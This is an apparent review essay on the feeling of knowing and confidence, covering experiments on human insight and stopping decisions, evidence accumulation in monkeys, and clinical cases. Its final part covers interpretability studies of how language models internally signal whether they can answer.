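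The effect also appears with beliefs that nobody can easily prove or refute. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed two samples of 1,500 people claims with a scrambled word, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" (illusion). On a scale from 1 to 12, the first sample rated the truth of claims at 7.2 on average when they had an aha moment and 6.4 when they didn't. In the second sample, the averages were 7.3 and 6.5.

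In these comparisons, the belief could be causing the aha moment rather than the other way round. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, and so be more likely to have an aha moment.

A comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People who unscrambled a word in the claim gave higher ratings than people who read the finished claim (6.6 compared with 5.8 in the first sample). However, Laukkonen and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no anagrams or had no aha moments, which removed far more people from the unscrambling group than from the reading group.

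Their next experiment had groups of similar size after exclusions. People who unscrambled the word while looking at the claim rated claims 6.9 on average. People who judged each claim first and then unscrambled a word from a different claim gave an average of 6.0, so unscrambling a word in a claim does seem to make the claim more believable. The aha moment might explain this, but people may also have become more involved with a claim because they had to complete it themselves.

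Another group saw the anagram without the claim, solved it, waited 10 seconds and then saw the claim. Their average was also 6.0. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the aha moment and the claim have to occur together. But the experiment can't show whether the delay mattered, because this group also never saw the anagram as part of the claim.

### Deciding when to stop

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents because that number comes to mind at once and feels right. Ackerman and Thompson use the term "feeling of rightness" for how right a first solution feels. It is a kind of confidence that comes while the person can still change their mind.

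Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) had people answer each reasoning problem twice. They first gave the answer that came to mind first and rated how right it felt. They could then take as long as they liked to think before giving a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

A first answer feels right partly because it comes quickly. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), faster first answers felt more right on two kinds of reasoning problem, and people then thought about them less before moving on.

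So the feeling of rightness is one of the things that make people stop thinking. A person who thinks of "10 cents" and feels sure of it will stop there, while one who feels uneasy may go on to check the answer and find that $1.10 minus 10 cents is only 90 cents more than 10 cents. The first person's thinking has finished, but only because the answer felt right, so the feeling isn't independent evidence that they thought for long enough.

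People are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. If they always worked until they reached a fixed level of confidence, say 80%, they would be about equally confident in quick and slow answers. In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), Ackerman explored why people are less confident in slow answers. In some of the experiments, people rated their confidence every 15 seconds while they worked on word puzzles. Their confidence tended to rise while they worked, or to stay low on the hardest puzzles, but they still ended up less confident in the answers that took longest.

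Ackerman proposes that people lower their standards as time passes. Someone might insist on being 90% sure in the first 15 seconds but accept 60% after a minute. People also have a time limit, after which they stop however confident they are. This would explain why people give slow answers they don't much believe in. It might also help explain why warmth rises before errors, since a solver whose standards are falling is getting closer to giving an answer, even if they are no closer to the right one.

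The older explanation is that people take slowness as a sign that they are probably wrong. If so, confidence in an unsolved puzzle should usually fall over time, but Ackerman's ratings rose. The older explanation could still be partly right if people found better candidate answers as they worked, and this raised their confidence more than the passing time lowered it.

Lowering one's standards can be sensible, because another minute on a hard puzzle may gain little. When Ackerman also let people give up by answering "I don't know", they did so on about 25% of the word puzzles, and 55% of the answers they gave were correct. On problems with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat and ball problem, they gave up only 7% of the time, although only about 35% of their answers were correct.

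Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, extends the model by proposing that people give up when their confidence falls below a level that doesn't change with time. The evidence comes from three experiments with 596 people in total. In the first, people completed analogies such as "Chick is to hen as calf is to …" by choosing from several options. They rated their confidence in each answer and then either submitted it or opted out. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out left the score unchanged, so it was worth submitting any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right.

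| Group | Confidence in submitted answers | Submitted answers correct | Confidence when opting out | Opted-out answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students, "don't know" | 73% | 74% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 online participants, "don't know" | 81% | 74% | 39% | 34% |
| 50 online participants, "skip" | 80% | 77% | 37% | 37% |

People mostly chose well which questions to opt out of, and their average confidence was close to their success rate. For submitted answers, people were again less confident the longer they had taken (average correlations from −.29 to −.40). For the answers they opted out of, the average correlation between time and confidence was close to zero in all three groups, as the new rule predicts.

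The second result is less secure than the first. People opted out of only 13% to 15% of the problems, or about three to five each, which is too few to show whether each person's level stayed the same. The correlations also varied greatly between people. Some people may become readier to give up as time passes while others become more reluctant, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

People didn't give up quickly, either. The students took an average of 32 seconds on the problems they opted out of and 30 on the ones they answered, and the online groups took about 50% longer to opt out than to answer. Everyone had to choose an answer before opting out, which may have slowed them down. But in the 2014 data, where people could say "I don't know" without answering first, those who used both options took an average of 44 seconds to give up and 26 to submit an answer.

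## Decisions measured as they form, and clinical cases

Nobody can say how much of the rope problem someone has solved after 30 seconds. Much simpler decisions are easier to follow, because researchers can control the evidence from moment to moment and sometimes record neurons' activity while the decision forms. In the most common task, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots and judges whether it is drifting left or right. Some of the dots move together and the rest jump around at random, and the judgement gets harder as fewer dots move together.

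### Adding up evidence

According to evidence accumulation models, each moment of viewing gives the brain a weak clue about the direction. The brain adds up the clues and stops when one direction is far enough ahead.

Suppose that left and right are equally likely, and that each clue points to the true direction with a probability of 0.6. A clue for "left" is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the dots are moving left as it is if they are moving right. So each clue for "left" multiplies the odds of left by 1.5, and each clue for "right" divides them by 1.5. Only the lead matters, which means that three clues to none gives the same odds as 13 to ten. If the process stops as soon as one side leads by four clues, the numbers are:

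| Lead | Odds that the leading side is correct | As a probability | Chance that it will be the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 79% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 91% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% | 100% |

With a lead of three, the process has not finished, but 77% is exactly the right level of confidence, because over many decisions the side with that lead would be correct 77% of the time. The verdict can still change, since the other side has a 9% chance of being the first to lead by four. Even when the process has finished, the decision is wrong 16% of the time.

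The last two columns show that someone with a lead of three should be 77% sure that the leading side is correct, but 91% sure that they will end up choosing it.

These figures assume that the person knows how reliable the clues are. Suppose that half the trials are easy, with clues that are right 90% of the time, and that the person can't tell which kind of trial they are on. A lead of three clues to none then gives a 94% chance of being correct, because it probably comes from an easy trial. A lead of 13 to 10 gives only 77%, because an easy trial would almost never produce ten wrong clues. A quick answer can therefore deserve more confidence than a slow one with the same lead, which may be part of why fast first answers feel right.

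### Monkeys and the sure reward

A monkey can show how confident it is by choosing between a risky reward and a sure one. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) showed two rhesus monkeys moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct choice earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had gone. Looking at this target always earned a drink about 80% as large. To get as much to drink as possible, a monkey should take the sure reward whenever its chance of being correct is below about 80%.

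The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were also more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. A simple rule such as "take the sure reward when few dots move together" would not produce this difference, because it depends only on how hard the trial is. The difference remained even when the researchers replayed exactly the same dots, so the monkeys' choice to take or turn down the sure reward must have depended partly on something inside them that varied from trial to trial.

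Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to plan eye movements. Each neuron fired more when the monkey was about to choose the target in one place and less when it was about to choose the opposite target. When the monkey later took the sure reward, the firing rate had usually stayed between these two levels, even before the third target appeared, when the monkey didn't yet know whether it would have that option.

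The firing rates varied less from trial to trial than a mixture of high and low rates would, although such a mixture could also produce an intermediate average. Random fluctuations in firing also predicted the bets when the motion's strength stayed the same. Each neuron had only a small effect, as expected if many neurons contribute.

Kiani and Shadlen explained the monkeys' behaviour well with an accumulation model in which confidence depends on both the lead and the elapsed time. They fitted the model's three adjustable numbers to the rate of sure bets and to accuracy on trials without the third target. The model then correctly predicted how accurate the monkeys would be when they turned down the sure reward.

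In this model, accumulation ends either when one side's lead reaches a threshold or when the dots disappear. An intermediate firing rate would usually mean that the dots disappeared first. So low confidence tended to go with a process that had been cut short, and high confidence with one that had reached the threshold or come close. None of the earlier experiments comes as close to showing a signal of completion. But the signal seems to reflect the size of the lead and how long it took to build up, which are only loosely related to completion. A process that stopped just short of the threshold would produce nearly as much confidence as one that reached it.

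### After the decision

Some work on a decision continues after it reaches the threshold. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016), people reported the direction of the dots by moving a handle to a high-confidence or low-confidence target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but the four people in the main analysis still changed course on between 2.0% and 8.8% of trials.

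They still had unused information from the dots they had already seen, although they had no new dots to look at. Signals take time to travel from the eye and to reach the arm, so the last 400 milliseconds or so of motion came too late to affect the first choice. This late motion tended to support that choice when people switched from low to high confidence, and to point the other way when they switched direction.

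All four people changed their confidence more often than their direction. These changes raised the score by an average of 0.7 to 1.1 points per trial in which they occurred, and three of the four people corrected more errors than they introduced.

So people kept weighing the evidence after the decision to move had finished. Someone who felt sure as their hand started moving was right that they had chosen, but could still feel less sure a moment later.

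Late evidence may not explain every change of mind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people also changed their minds when no new evidence was available after the first decision. Most of these changes followed unusually slow first responses, which suggests a different cause.

### Where confidence comes from

On Kiani and Shadlen's account, the brain works out confidence from the decision signal and the time the decision took. This simple account has trouble explaining why people often press the wrong key and know at once that they have made a mistake. If choice and confidence came from the same signal at the same moment, nobody could be more than 50% sure that they had just chosen wrongly, because that signal would have made them choose the other option.

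Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010), in *Two-Stage Dynamic Signal Detection*, add a second stage. As *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* explains, the person keeps accumulating evidence for a while after choosing, and the final total determines their confidence. If the later evidence goes against the choice, they can realise it was wrong.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose a more thorough separation, in which confidence is an inference about a decision system that is connected to the system judging it but distinct from it. The calculation is the same as for judging someone else's performance. To judge whether a friend's quiz answer is right, you would use what you know about the question and how reliable the friend usually is. On this model, a person could be sure of a wrong answer because they overestimate their own reliability,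 even if they weigh the evidence correctly.

Confidence in wrong answers can help distinguish the models. Van den Berg and colleagues had four people report choice and confidence in one movement, and three were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. Stronger motion also leads to quicker decisions, and people are more confident in quick decisions. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* reports that past experiments often found this pattern with simultaneous reports and the opposite pattern when people gave their confidence after choosing. Models with a second stage predict the opposite pattern because strong motion that continues to count after a wrong choice will soon undermine that choice.

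People also keep gathering evidence for confidence after they have privately made up their minds. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, observers saw a series of striped patches and judged which of two categories the patches came from. They tended to settle on a category before the series ended but still used the later patches to judge how confident to be.

Later evidence therefore affects confidence when there is time for it. It is harder to show that people also estimate their own reliability separately. Van den Berg and colleagues found that people's final confidence reports separated correct choices from errors better than their first reports did. An experimenter who collected only the final reports might have attributed this separation to a separate system for judging decisions, but a few hundred milliseconds of extra evidence could explain it. The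 Bayesian model also predicts both patterns of confidence in errors, so the difference between them doesn't require two systems.

People also don't always weigh evidence as they should when judging how confident to be. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 28 people saw displays that made them slightly more confident but not detectably more accurate. Those whose confidence rose most also changed their minds less often (r = −.69). Such displays raise confidence because people often give too much weight to evidence that supports their choice. But Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) found the opposite bias in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, which reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who had judged the average colour of eight shapes. These people gave too much weight to shapes that conflicted with their choice. Either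 bias can make confidence differ from the probability that the evidence justifies, and nobody has settled when each one applies.

### Confidence before the end, and a possible completion flag

Confidence could form during a decision or only once it is over. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch trained monkeys to report a choice and their confidence in it with a single eye movement. A model that processes evidence for choice and confidence in parallel fitted the monkeys' behaviour well, and the researchers rejected a model that handles them one after the other.

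Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, looked for confidence in recordings of between 54 and 203 neurons at a time in two monkeys. Many models describe a decision as a race between a signal for left and a signal for right, which ends when one of them reaches a fixed level. Because the winning signal always finishes at the same level, its final level should not indicate whether the choice is correct. The sign of a doubtful decision would be a losing signal that had also come close to that level.

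The recordings didn't match this account. A simple statistical method could partly distinguish correct choices from errors using the activity of neurons on the winning side just before the monkey reported its choice (AUROC 0.72). Neurons on the losing side were less informative. The average firing rate on the winning side reached a standard level, but some neurons fired more when the motion was strong and others when the decision had taken a long time. Together they carried both kinds of information needed for a good estimate of confidence.

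Information about accuracy appeared about 190 milliseconds after the dots began to move, and information about the choice after about 165 milliseconds, a difference too small to be reliable. Like the scalp signals in the arithmetic experiments, this information was present well before the response. It became clearer as the decision went on and peaked near the response. But these monkeys never reported their confidence or made a bet, so Zylberberg and Shadlen can't show that the monkeys used it.

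In these experiments, a single eye movement reported both that the monkey had decided and what it had decided, so the results can't distinguish a signal of one from a signal of the other. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) separated the two reports. The monkeys used one action to report that they had reached a decision and, after an enforced delay, another to report which direction they had chosen. Largely different groups of neurons in the same brain area represented the end of the decision and the chosen direction. Activity in the neurons representing direction also predicted later activity in those representing the end of the decision.

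The second group of neurons resembles a program's completion flag, since its activity depends on the process whose end it marks. However, the monkeys had learned a special action to report that they had finished, and the neurons might have been preparing that action. Ordinary decisions may not involve a separate group.

### Job offers

A person may also settle on a choice before they feel sure of it. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) describe asking 24 colleagues with two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues gave themselves a 66% chance of taking the job they favoured. If that had been accurate, about eight of them would have taken the other job. Only one did, so 96% of their predictions were right.

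Yudkowsky (2007) inferred in *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* that once people can guess what they will decide, they have probably already decided, and that they can usually guess within half a second of hearing the question. If so, many decisions are finished while the person still feels undecided.

The figures don't establish this, because a choice can be predictable before the person has made it. In the dots example, someone with a lead of two clues is 69% sure that the leading side is correct and has a 79% chance of choosing it, although they are still deciding. That chance is even higher if they expect few new clues. The colleagues may already have known most of what they would ever know about the two jobs. Some may also have given the chance that a job was the better one, when Griffin and Tversky had asked for the chance that they would take it.

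An early draft of the paper, included in Tversky's 1990 report *Decision Under Conflict*, calls the observation "suggestive but not conclusive", noting that people may enjoy feeling free to choose or may not want to seem overconfident. In a follow-up it describes, 60 Stanford students predicted which statements they would pick in a poll on social and political questions. Their average confidence was 81%, and when they took the poll a couple of months later, 87% of their predictions were correct. They were still underconfident, but by 6 percentage points instead of 30.

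People are sometimes overconfident about their own behaviour. Vallone, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others*, asked students to predict what they would do later in the academic year. The students were 79% confident and 69% accurate. This doesn't contradict the job-offer result, because events over several months can change what a person does, but it casts doubt on a general rule about changing one's mind.

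The half-second is Yudkowsky's own estimate. Griffin and Tversky's colleagues had presumably been thinking about their offers for some time, and nobody recorded when each made up their mind. The job offers are good evidence that people can be closer to a settled choice than they say.

### Checking, seizures and false memories

Going back to check the stove is a more everyday example of finishing without feeling sure. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers operate a gas stove on a computer screen. Some repeatedly turned the gas rings on and off and checked them, while others checked light bulbs for the same length of time. Everyone then checked the stove one last time and tried to remember what they had done.

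Both groups remembered the last check about equally well. But those who had repeatedly checked the stove found their memory of that check less vivid and detailed, and they trusted it less. Van den Hout and Kindt argue that repeatedly checking the stove makes it so familiar that people stop taking in the details of each check. They then treat the lack of detail as a sign that they can't rely on their memory.

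This effect is surprising because familiarity raises the feeling of knowing in most of the memory experiments. Here it took away the vivid details that people use to judge whether they remember something. Checking again to feel sure would then make people less sure, which may help explain why some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep checking. The two experiments had only about 40 people each, so they could have missed a small drop in accuracy, but the loss of trust was clearly out of proportion to any loss of memory.

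Some people with a rare form of epilepsy report feeling completely certain during seizures without being able to name anything in particular that they have understood. Picard (2013), in *State of Belief, Subjective Certainty and Bliss as a Product of Cortical Dysfunction*, discusses these seizures, which also bring intense happiness and a sense that everything is clear. Picard links them to the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, and suggests that they interrupt the signals that normally register a mismatch between what the brain expects and what happens. Without those signals, everything would seem right.

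If these descriptions are accurate, a person can feel certain even when no computation has produced an answer. But the descriptions come from a few patients recalling a brief and overwhelming experience, and "certainty" may be the closest word they could find for something quite unlike being sure of a name or a sum. The idea that missing mismatch signals explain the feeling is still a hypothesis.

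People who confabulate, usually after brain damage, describe things that never happened, with no intention to deceive, and may act on these false memories. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might insist that they were at work that morning and get ready to go back. In *Mechanisms of Spontaneous Confabulations*, Gilboa and colleagues (2006) studied patients with damage caused by a burst blood vessel near the front of the brain. They explain confabulation as a failure to check what memory produces. A healthy person who pictured themselves at the office would usually sense very quickly that the memory was out of place. In confabulating patients this sense seems to fail, so a false memory feels as right as a true one.

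When patients confabulate, their search of memory has finished and returned something, as it does for someone who confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Unlike that person, they can hold on to the memory when everything around them contradicts it. Gilboa and colleagues studied only a handful of such patients, and injuries of this kind often impair memory and reasoning in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether the faulty check is the cause.

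A few clear cases are enough to show that certainty and results can occur without each other, but they can't show how often this happens. Doctors noticed the patients with seizures and false memories because their experiences were so unusual, and van den Hout and Kindt designed their task to produce distrust.

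## Language models: signals before an answer exists

A brain injury usually changes several things at once, so it's hard to tell what a patient's certainty depends on. This is easier to study in language models, because researchers can read every number a model computes while answering a question, change some of them and run the same question again. They also have an exact record of when the answer was finished, which the experiments on people lacked.

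Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer.

### Looking inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates every list, partly with information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

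Researchers can examine a model's activations after it has read "What is the capital of Australia?" but before it has written anything. A signal at that point can't show that the model has finished answering. It could come from an early trace of the answer, because the middle layers may contain something close to "Canberra" before the last layer produces it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from these activations. Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for questions the model goes on to answer correctly and (1, 1) for questions it gets wrong. The averages differ only in the first number, and the midpoint between 3 and 1 is 2. If a new question has activations (2.5, 4), its first number is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the probe predicts a correct answer.

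A probe shows that the information is there, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations and see how the output changes. In causal tracing, they disrupt the output by scrambling the part of the question that names its subject, then restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring the activations at one place brings back the original output, they carried information the output depends on.

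### Familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few "features" out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost exclusively for one group. A known-name feature responded to "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Even the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. In the smaller model, these features separated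 the groups best from about layer 9 of 26, well before the model produces any output.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model refuse to answer almost all of them, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The changes made to the activations were about twice the size of the activations, so the experiment shows that the features can control refusals, but not how much they normally do.

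Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which refusal appears to be the default. Features for "can't answer" become active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppress the refusal and the model answers "Basketball". If researchers strengthen the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model answers with a seemingly random sport or with chess. However, strengthening the unknown-name features doesn't make it refuse the question about Jordan, so this account of the mechanism must be incomplete.

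The model can also recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined to name a paper. In the Karpathy case, some known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. It seems that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then named a plausible paper.

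This is a lot like cue familiarity in people. The students who were asked which state Yale is in also recognised the name and gave wrong answers. Familiarity may also decide whether a person starts to search their memory, and the name features in Gemma similarly affect retrieval. Later layers normally retrieve facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature makes those layers draw less on that position, even when the model has facts about the name.

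The evidence for familiarity is weaker here than in the experiments on people. Psychologists made a cue more familiar without teaching anyone the answer, but Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by how many facts the model got right. Their features could reflect stored facts about LeBron James rather than just how often his name appeared in the training data. The default refusal also has no obvious counterpart in people. Companies train chat models to decline such questions, and without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

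A model can recognise a name and still be unable to answer a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, active just before the answer, that partly distinguished correct answers from errors in a small Gemma model (AUROC 0.73). It also responded to sentences such as one about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", so it may represent missing information in general, not only information the model lacks.

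### A judgement that peaks late

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a functional feeling of knowing by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 20%, the score is 0.75.

They used causal tracing to find where this judgement forms in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. In models of very different sizes, the signal was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In a 28-layer model, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 for all six wordings they tried, including ones that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers or letters. Earlier research had traced factual recall to layers about a third of the way through.

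This is consistent with the model first recalling the answer and then checking whether it succeeded, which would make the judgement something like a completion flag. But the figure for factual recall comes from experiments on other models with other prompts, and a model asked only whether it can answer may never recall the answer. The late peak may also come partly from preparing to write "yes" or "no", since any reply has to reach the final token before the model can write it.

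In the few examples that Fu and colleagues show from a larger model, the late signal appeared both when the model's judgement was right and when it was wrong. So the signal seems to reflect the model's judgement of whether it can answer, which may be mistaken. Name recognition, which happens earlier in Gemma, could be one input to that judgement.

### Training in new facts

If a model judged its knowledge by detecting stored answers, the judgement should keep up when the model learns new ones. Fu and colleagues tested this by training seven models to answer factual questions. Afterwards, they measured how well each model's yes/no judgement separated the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong:

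| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

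Every model became more accurate, but the AUROC fell in six of the seven. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the AUROC fell by 0.220, which left the judgement barely better than guessing.

The other five falls were all smaller than 0.05, and the two smallest models were close to guessing from the start, so "six of seven" makes the result sound stronger than it is. In a separate set of experiments, though, the AUROC of the 3B model again fell to 0.519, and that of the 7B model fell from 0.735 to 0.592.

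The models didn't simply become too cautious or too bold. The 3B model had already responded "no" to 68% of the questions it could answer, and this rose to 86%. The 14B model had responded "yes" to 50% of the questions it got wrong, and this rose to 59%.

A less interesting explanation is that training a model on nothing but answers may disrupt how it responds to yes/no questions, without affecting any information it has about its own knowledge. Fu and colleagues also inserted 200 facts by editing a model's weights directly, which avoids this kind of training. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This is consistent with the training result, but the drop in AUROC is small and comes from a single experiment.

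Training the models on the judgement as well raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven, and the models kept most or all of their gains in accuracy. In two older Llama 2 models, the AUROC stayed at 0.5 throughout. So most of the models could learn to judge their new knowledge, but didn't do so automatically.

A judgement trained in this way can also go out of date. Fu and colleagues trained one after a first round of new facts and left it unchanged through two more rounds. It still ranked the questions fairly well, with its AUROC falling only from 0.798 to 0.754. But the share of wrongly answered questions that got a "yes" rose from 46% to 75%, which made a "yes" much less informative. When they retrained the judgement after each round, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and that share was about 20% after the final round.

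These results are hard to explain by trace access. A monitor like the one Hart proposed would detect new entries as soon as they were in memory. The models seem instead to have learned which signs usually accompany being able to answer, and those signs became less reliable when the models' knowledge changed.

### Misleading context

Fu and colleagues also tested what affects their trained judgement by adding short texts before 1,460 trivia questions. They removed any text that contained the right answer.

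| Text before the question | Average score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 40% |

The incorrect sentences produced the highest scores and the lowest accuracy. Familiarity might explain this, but an incorrect sentence may also suggest a wrong answer, which would make accessibility the closer comparison.

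Neither hypothesis easily explains why unrelated words reduced the score from 0.60 to 0.18, since the question was as familiar as before and the model answered it just as well. Perhaps the judgement depends on whether the whole prompt resembles the prompts associated with success in training.

The judgement was also higher when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Fu and colleagues found 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The average judgement was 0.41 when the most common wrong answer appeared in at most a fifth of the attempts, and 0.81 when it appeared in more than four-fifths. The overall correlation was only 0.24, and just 31 questions were in the top group.

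A model that always gives the same wrong answer is like a person who thinks only of Sydney when asked for Australia's capital. But in Koriat's experiments, students felt equally sure about deceptive questions whether other students had given many different wrong answers or only a few. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because disagreement among students is different from one person wavering between answers. Fu and colleagues didn't run these tests on an untrained model, so the sensitivity to context and repeated mistakes could come from training.

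### Before and after the options appear

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B difficult questions with four options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen option and by a rating in words, which it gave after being shown its answer. They then tested whether probes could predict these two measures from the model's activations before it answered.

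At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, the probes predicted almost none of the variation in either measure. Just before the answer, after the model had processed the options, they predicted 58% of the variation in probability and 39% of the variation in the ratings. The same activations predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.59, and the probability of the chosen option did little better, at 0.62.

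Before Gemma answered, its activations contained much more information about how confident it would be than about whether it would be right. This may not hold for every model. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its chosen option separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.90 on questions from the same source.

The near-zero result at the end of the question also doesn't rule out that the model has a signal of whether it can answer. Both measures concern a choice between four options, and the difficulty of that choice depends on the options. For example, someone who has never heard of the award can still eliminate "Golden Gate".

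Kumaran and colleagues then let the models abstain. To steer Gemma, they took 50 questions it had answered correctly and compared its activations on the 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with those on the 25 where the preference was weaker. They added the difference to its activations on other questions, or subtracted it. Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 67% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% when steered towards high confidence. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used.

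Whether Gemma answers therefore depends on something in its activations before the answer, but it's less clear that this is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it could just be a direction for abstaining. They attribute about 67% of the effect to probability shifting from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

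The GPT-4o results do not have this problem. The model's confidence when it had no option to abstain predicted whether it would abstain later much better than question difficulty did. In Gemma, any information about correctness that the activations contained beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on confidence and not on privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

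### Predicting success from the question alone

For open-ended questions, a model's activations at the end of the question contain more information about whether its answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open models to predict correctness from the question alone. They used simple probes that compare average activations for right and wrong answers. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then tested them on other kinds of question too.

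They compared the probes with two alternatives. One was a text-based predictor, trained on each model's successes and failures but able to see only a numerical summary of the question made by a different model. The other was the confidence that the model stated when asked. The average AUROCs over the six models were:

| Questions | Probe | Text-based predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
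| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Short sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Stated confidence was a poor guide for most of the models. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews other studies in which a model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. A model's report can therefore leave out information that its activations contain.

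Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the probes measure something about the model's own abilities. The text-based predictor was slightly better on trivia but much worse on most of the other questions, where the probes still worked. Some models also answered "I don't know" unprompted, and the questions where they did so had especially low probe scores, so the probes seem to detect something related to whether the model attempts an answer.

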